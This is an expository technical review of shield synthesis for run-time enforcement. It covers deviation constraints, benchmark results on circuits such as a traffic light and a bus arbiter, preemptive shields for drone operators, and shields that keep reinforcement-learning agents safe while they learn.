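The number k limits how long a deviation may last after an error. It does not limit how many steps the shield changes in total, or how many signals it changes in each step. The hard constraint in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, by Pandya and Wakankar, can express other limits. It is a formula about two signals, one for whether the design is obeying the requirement and one for whether the shield is deviating. They compare four such constraints:

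- A burst shield has no constraint on deviation.
- A k-shield may never deviate for more than k steps in a row, even if the design keeps making errors.
- A k-stabilizing shield has this limit only while the design makes no error.
- An e,d-shield may deviate in at most d steps during any stretch of a run that contains at most e errors.

The last of these is new and limits the total number of deviations. Like the k-stabilizing shield, it may not start deviating without an error.

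Their tool can then minimize deviation within the chosen constraint. It gives one point for every output signal that the shield leaves unchanged and picks the outputs with the highest average score over the next H steps across all possible inputs. With H = 0, it scores only the current step, as in the method of Wu and colleagues.

Pandya and Wakankar tested this on one requirement with one input and two outputs. The next table gives the long-run share of steps in which the shield copied the design's outputs, and the longest deviation while the design met the requirement.

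| Shield | Share of steps copied | Longest deviation without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Burst shield | 0.25 | unlimited |
| k-stabilizing, k = 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| k-stabilizing, k = 3 | 0.60 | 3 |
| e,d-shield, e = 1, d = 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| e,d-shield, e = 1, d = 2 | 0.72 | 1 |
| e,d-shield, e = 1, d = 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| All of these types, minimized with H = 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| All of these types, minimized with H = 10 | 0.86 | 0 |

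The k-shield is missing because no shield can keep to its limit if the design makes too many errors in a row.

The burst shield's score of 0.25 is what a shield would get if its output did not depend on the design. Two output signals have four possible combinations of values, so a random output matches a fixed one a quarter of the time. The k-stabilizing shield did worse with k = 3 than with k = 1. A looser limit permits more corrections, and without minimization the tool selected among them by a fixed order of preference unrelated to the design. The 2017 algorithm avoids this loss because it finds the smallest k itself, whereas Pandya and Wakankar's tool requires the user to supply k.

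Once the tool minimized deviation, all the constraint types in the table led to the same shield for each value of H. Pandya and Wakankar note that theory does not guarantee this, and a single requirement is little evidence that it holds in general. They recommend combining a hard constraint, which covers the worst case, with minimization, which improves the average.

The averages also assume that every combination of the input and the design's outputs is equally likely at every step. A design with such random outputs would make errors constantly. The scores are useful for ranking shields, but a shield attached to a mostly correct design should copy it far more often than 86% of the time.

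Counting changed signals works for outputs that are either on or off. For real-valued outputs, *Shield Synthesis for Real* adds a preference for corrections that keep the signal smooth, because a value that satisfies the safety property can still make the signal jump in a way the rest of the system cannot handle.

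## Tests on circuits, and the step to human operators and learning agents

Bloem and colleagues tested their tool on a traffic light controller, a bus arbiter and a list of common properties. The 2017 paper tested newer kinds of shield on the arbiter and the list, then made the shielded system, rather than a circuit, a person flying a drone.

### A traffic light with two bugs

The traffic light controller came from the manual of VIS, a verification program. It controls the lights where a highway crosses a farm road, using a timer and a car sensor on the farm road. The shield enforced the three rules already described for this crossing: the lights are never green on both roads at once, both are red for an emergency vehicle, and both are red between green on one road and green on the other.

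Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs that ordinary testing could easily miss. With the first, the controller switched directly from rg to gr if the last car left the farm road at one particular moment. With the second, the controller turned only the highway light red when an emergency vehicle approached, and left the farm road light unchanged.

In the published run, which covers steps 0 to 15, the shield changes the output only in steps 7 and 12. In step 7 the controller jumps from rg to gr, and the shield sends rr instead. It can then copy the controller's gr in step 8. In step 12 an emergency vehicle approaches while the controller gives the farm road a green light, and the shield again sends rr. An emergency vehicle also approaches in step 1, but the bug does no harm there because the farm road's light is already red.

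The tool built this shield in a fraction of a second. After optimization the circuit had 5 latches, which store one bit each, and 41 logic gates. Two latches would be enough, since the shield has to distinguish only three states. Without the rule about changing lights, the shield needed no latches and three gates, one for each "and" in the formulas for h′ and f′.

### One blocked burst, three lost steps

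The arbiter test used the specification of ARM's AMBA bus. One of its rules, Guarantee 3, prevents interruptions to a "burst" of four transfers. Once a burst starts, no other access may start until a ready signal has been true in four steps, including the step in which the burst started.

The planted bug made the arbiter count the first step even when the ready signal was false. In the published run, a burst starts in step 3 without the ready signal, so it should last through step 7. The arbiter finishes counting after step 6 and starts the next burst in step 7, one step too early, but the shield blocks it.

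This is the shield's only deviation, so the run fits k = 1. But the shield does not notify the arbiter of the correction, so the arbiter keeps counting as if its second burst had begun. It cannot start another before step 11, although the rule would have allowed one from step 8. The bus stands idle for three steps, and the blocked access never takes place. Neither effect changes k, because the arbiter and the shield both output "no start" in steps 8 to 10. A small k is therefore a poor measure of how much work is lost through a correction.

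The 1-stabilizing shield for this rule has 4 latches and 77 gates. Könighofer and colleagues also built an admissible shield for it, with 7 latches and 271 gates. The admissible shield gives no stronger guarantee of recovery here, because it behaves differently only where no limit on recovery exists.

### The same rules in two papers

Both papers also report how long synthesis takes as the set of arbiter rules grows. The table lists the six sets with the longest synthesis times, in seconds. "Signals" counts inputs and outputs together.

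| Rules | States | Signals | 2015 | 2017, with fail-safe mode | 2017, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 8 | 65 | 65 | 117 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 7 | 242 | 242 | 325 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 10 | over 3,600 | 45 (admissible) | 66 (admissible) |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 9 | over 3,600 | 98 (admissible) | 129 (admissible) |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 9 | over 3,600 | 432 (admissible) | 786 (admissible) |

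In 2015, Bloem and colleagues attributed the three time-outs to the number of states and signals. According to the 2017 paper, however, these are the three sets that have no k-stabilizing shield, so more time would not have helped. The admissible shields with a fail-safe mode took between 45 and 432 seconds on a machine with the same processor and memory, so size alone does not explain the time-outs.

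The original explanation may still be right for rules 1, 2, 4 and 5, because the k-stabilizing shield that Wu, Zeng and Wang reported for this set took only slightly longer than the one-hour limit of the 2015 test.

For the last set of tests, Könighofer and her co-authors used a list of common specification patterns that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett had published in 1999. The patterns are in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time. Some are liveness properties, which the researchers turned into safety properties by setting a deadline.

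Pattern 10 was the hardest. It requires, roughly, that after an event q, an event p must occur before r does. In 2015 the tool needed 5.4 seconds for a deadline of 12 steps, 38 seconds for 14 and 377 seconds for 16, while the circuit grew from 2,901 gates to 13,140. The automaton for the 16-step deadline has only 18 states. The automaton for pattern 8 with a deadline of 256 steps has 259 states, but the tool needed only 34 seconds for it, because an error there leaves fewer states to track.

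Pattern 10 with a deadline of 12 is also the property whose circuit grew to 49,840 gates without the fail-safe mode. Synthesis then took 168 seconds instead of 5.4. Handling repeated errors may not explain the whole increase, because the two results may come from different programs. Wherever the 2015 and 2017 tables both give a figure for k-stabilizing shields with a fail-safe mode, the figures are identical, down to hundredths of a second, so the 2017 paper apparently reuses the old results. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of the fail-safe mode with the change from a safety game to a Büchi game. Synthesis times for some of the smallest patterns support this suspicion, because they fall from 0.34 to 0.01 seconds without the fail-safe mode, which is supposed to save work.

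### What the circuit tests leave out

A shield is correct by construction, so a run with a planted bug illustrates the guarantee more than it tests it. The authors chose bugs that break the enforced rules, one at a time. Their runs don't show how often real designs break such rules, or whether the errors occur singly or in bursts.

The benchmarks are also few, and they mostly measure synthesis time and circuit size. Neither paper measures how much useful behaviour outside the specification the corrections preserve, and the blocked burst suggests that they sometimes remove it. Neither paper reports how much delay the extra gates add to the design's outputs.

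All the signals in these tests are on or off. *Shield Synthesis for Real* illustrates the limits of such signals with an engine controller, which must keep the error in the air-fuel mixture below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. If an engineer represents these conditions as two Boolean signals, a Boolean shield may make "below 0.2" false and "below 0.02" true, which is impossible for any number.

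Wu, Wang and their coauthors exclude impossible combinations before they solve the game. At run time, their shield estimates a suitable value from recent ones and calls a solver only if the estimate breaks a constraint. They tested it on seven applications, including cruise control, drones and blood glucose control, and reported corrections within half a millisecond. This is fast enough for a car but not for a bus arbiter, which must respond within one clock cycle. The errors were again artificial. In a driving simulation, for example, they made a car accelerate unexpectedly at an intersection, and the shield kept it from hitting another vehicle.

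In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025) generalized the idea to rules about integers, real numbers and other kinds of data. In their main example, the environment picks a number x and the system picks a number y at each step. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 in the next step. If x is at least 10, y must not exceed x in the same step. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the system picks 11 for y in the second step. The shield has to change y to 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

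On the 13 specifications from *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Rodríguez and colleagues report an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the older method. The true gap is probably smaller. The older figure adds the published times for the estimate and the solver, although the shield needs the solver only when the estimate fails. The older times also came from a 2019 computer, and Rodríguez and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of rerunning the method.

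### A shield in front of a drone operator

A shield behind a circuit can silently replace an output. Replacing a human operator's command this way is less attractive, because the operator will want to know why a drone ordered to one waypoint flew to another. Könighofer and colleagues therefore designed a preemptive shield, which gives the operator a list of safe actions to choose from before each decision.

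The construction is short. The algorithm solves the safety game for the winning region W. In automaton state q with input i, the shield then offers the actions

{a : δ(q, i, a) ∈ W},

where δ is the transition function of the safety automaton. After the operator has chosen, the shield follows the same transition and computes the next list.

Könighofer and colleagues tried this on the 15-waypoint map from the work on admissible shields. They synthesized a shield for both rule 1, which concerns directly connected waypoints, and rule 6, which gives the drone ten steps to reach a landing site once its battery is low. Synthesis took 1.6 seconds, compared with 690 seconds for an admissible shield for the same two rules.

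The main reason is that the preemptive shield needs no subset construction to track what a wrong output might have been meant to be. The operator's choice is always safe and the shield receives it as input, so tracking one state is enough. There is also no recovery phase. The game for rules 1 and 6 has only the 115 states of the safety automaton. The preemptive shield was computed on a 4.0 GHz Xeon and the admissible one on a 2.6 GHz laptop processor, but this difference cannot account for a factor of more than 400.

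The drawback is that the decision-maker must accept a list. An operator's screen can grey out forbidden waypoints, but an engineer would have to redesign an existing circuit to give it an input for the list.

The operator also gets an explanation of why an action is missing. It starts with an "unsafe core", a set of rules that is enough to make the action unsafe, but would not be if any rule were removed. In one simulated flight, the drone has spent two time steps in a restricted zone and must now leave. The shield offers loc3 and loc10, which are connected and outside the zone. It withholds loc12, which is connected but inside the zone, and the rule about the zone alone explains why.

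Sometimes the core needs two rules. When the battery is low, a waypoint may be too far from the landing site for the drone to get there in time. Ruling out this waypoint takes both the deadline and the rule about connected waypoints, because a drone that could jump anywhere would still meet the deadline.

The shield can then present a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to choose future inputs so that the system eventually violates some rule, whatever the operator does. A counterstrategy can be complicated because these inputs may depend on the operator's actions. Könighofer and colleagues prefer a "countertrace", a single fixed sequence of inputs that leads to a violation, but one does not always exist. They use a heuristic to look for one and show the operator a graph of the possible outcomes.

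Explanations make synthesis slower because the algorithm computes a shield for every subset of the rules. Four rules with 100 states took 12.5 seconds, longer than the two rules with 115 states. The results include no time for all six rules together, which have 63 non-empty subsets. The case study also reports no trials with operators, so it does not show whether the explanations help them.

### Learning agents

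In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of the trials may be dangerous, and penalizing accidents teaches the agent only after accidents have happened. The 2017 paper named learning systems as a direction for future research. Alshiekh, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues took this step in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), where a shield either lists the safe actions before the agent chooses or corrects the agent's choice.

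In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues look back on this work and cite the 2017 paper as the first on shields for reinforcement learning, although it contains no learning agent. The main benefits they see are that a shield with absolute guarantees prevents violations both during and after training, and that the agent often learns from fewer attempts because it wastes none on unsafe actions. In their demonstration, an agent delivers packages with a drone while a second drone tries to hit it. Over five runs, the shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

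The guarantee now depends on a model of the world. The rules for a traffic light involve only signals that the shield can read, so the guarantee holds wherever the light stands. But to enforce "never collide", the shield has to predict where each action leads. Könighofer and her coauthors write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model wrongly classifies a situation as harmless, the shield will not prevent it. A shield also cannot ensure that a camera system recognizes an obstacle correctly. The drone operator's shield already relied on a world model, in the form of a map.

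A worst-case model may leave no safe action at all, since another aircraft could always behave absurdly. Many newer shields therefore use probabilities and allow an action if the agent can still keep the risk below a limit afterwards. This is a weaker promise than it seems. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, action A is harmless, action B fails with probability 0.1, and the limit is 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows B in every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that always chooses B fails with probability

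1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

more than three times the limit. Könighofer and her coauthors accept this because the stricter alternative, which counts risks already taken, is hard to compute and tends to be too cautious.

They list three other drawbacks. A shield can slow learning by keeping the agent away from states it could have learned from. A shield that overwrites actions can cause the agent to credit the wrong action for a reward, unless the reward is assigned to the action actually taken. Finally, current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

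### Explanations return

One of the open questions at the end of the 2025 article is how to explain shields in ways that increase trust. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, with Könighofer as last author, propose an answer in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They replace the shield's long table of states and allowed actions with small decision trees, which check simple conditions in the current situation. A user can request three levels of detail.

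Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and the shield forbids it to keep its speed. The top level classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The next level adds that only braking is safe below 5 metres. The most detailed level shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres away after one step, and even braking would then end in a collision. This last explanation serves the same purpose as the 2017 counterstrategy, but it shows the most probable routes to an accident instead of the moves of a hostile environment.

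Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees for a simulated highway. The next table gives the number of entries in the shield's table and the number of nodes in each tree. The figures for the second level are averages.

| Highway scenario | Shield's table | One tree for everything | Top level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
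| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Splitting the tree into levels helps a lot when the car can change its speed, but hardly at all otherwise. Questions supplied by the user, such as how far away the nearest vehicle is, also help, and Rieder and colleagues hope to generate these automatically. They measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work, so there is still no evidence that these trees help people understand a shield better.
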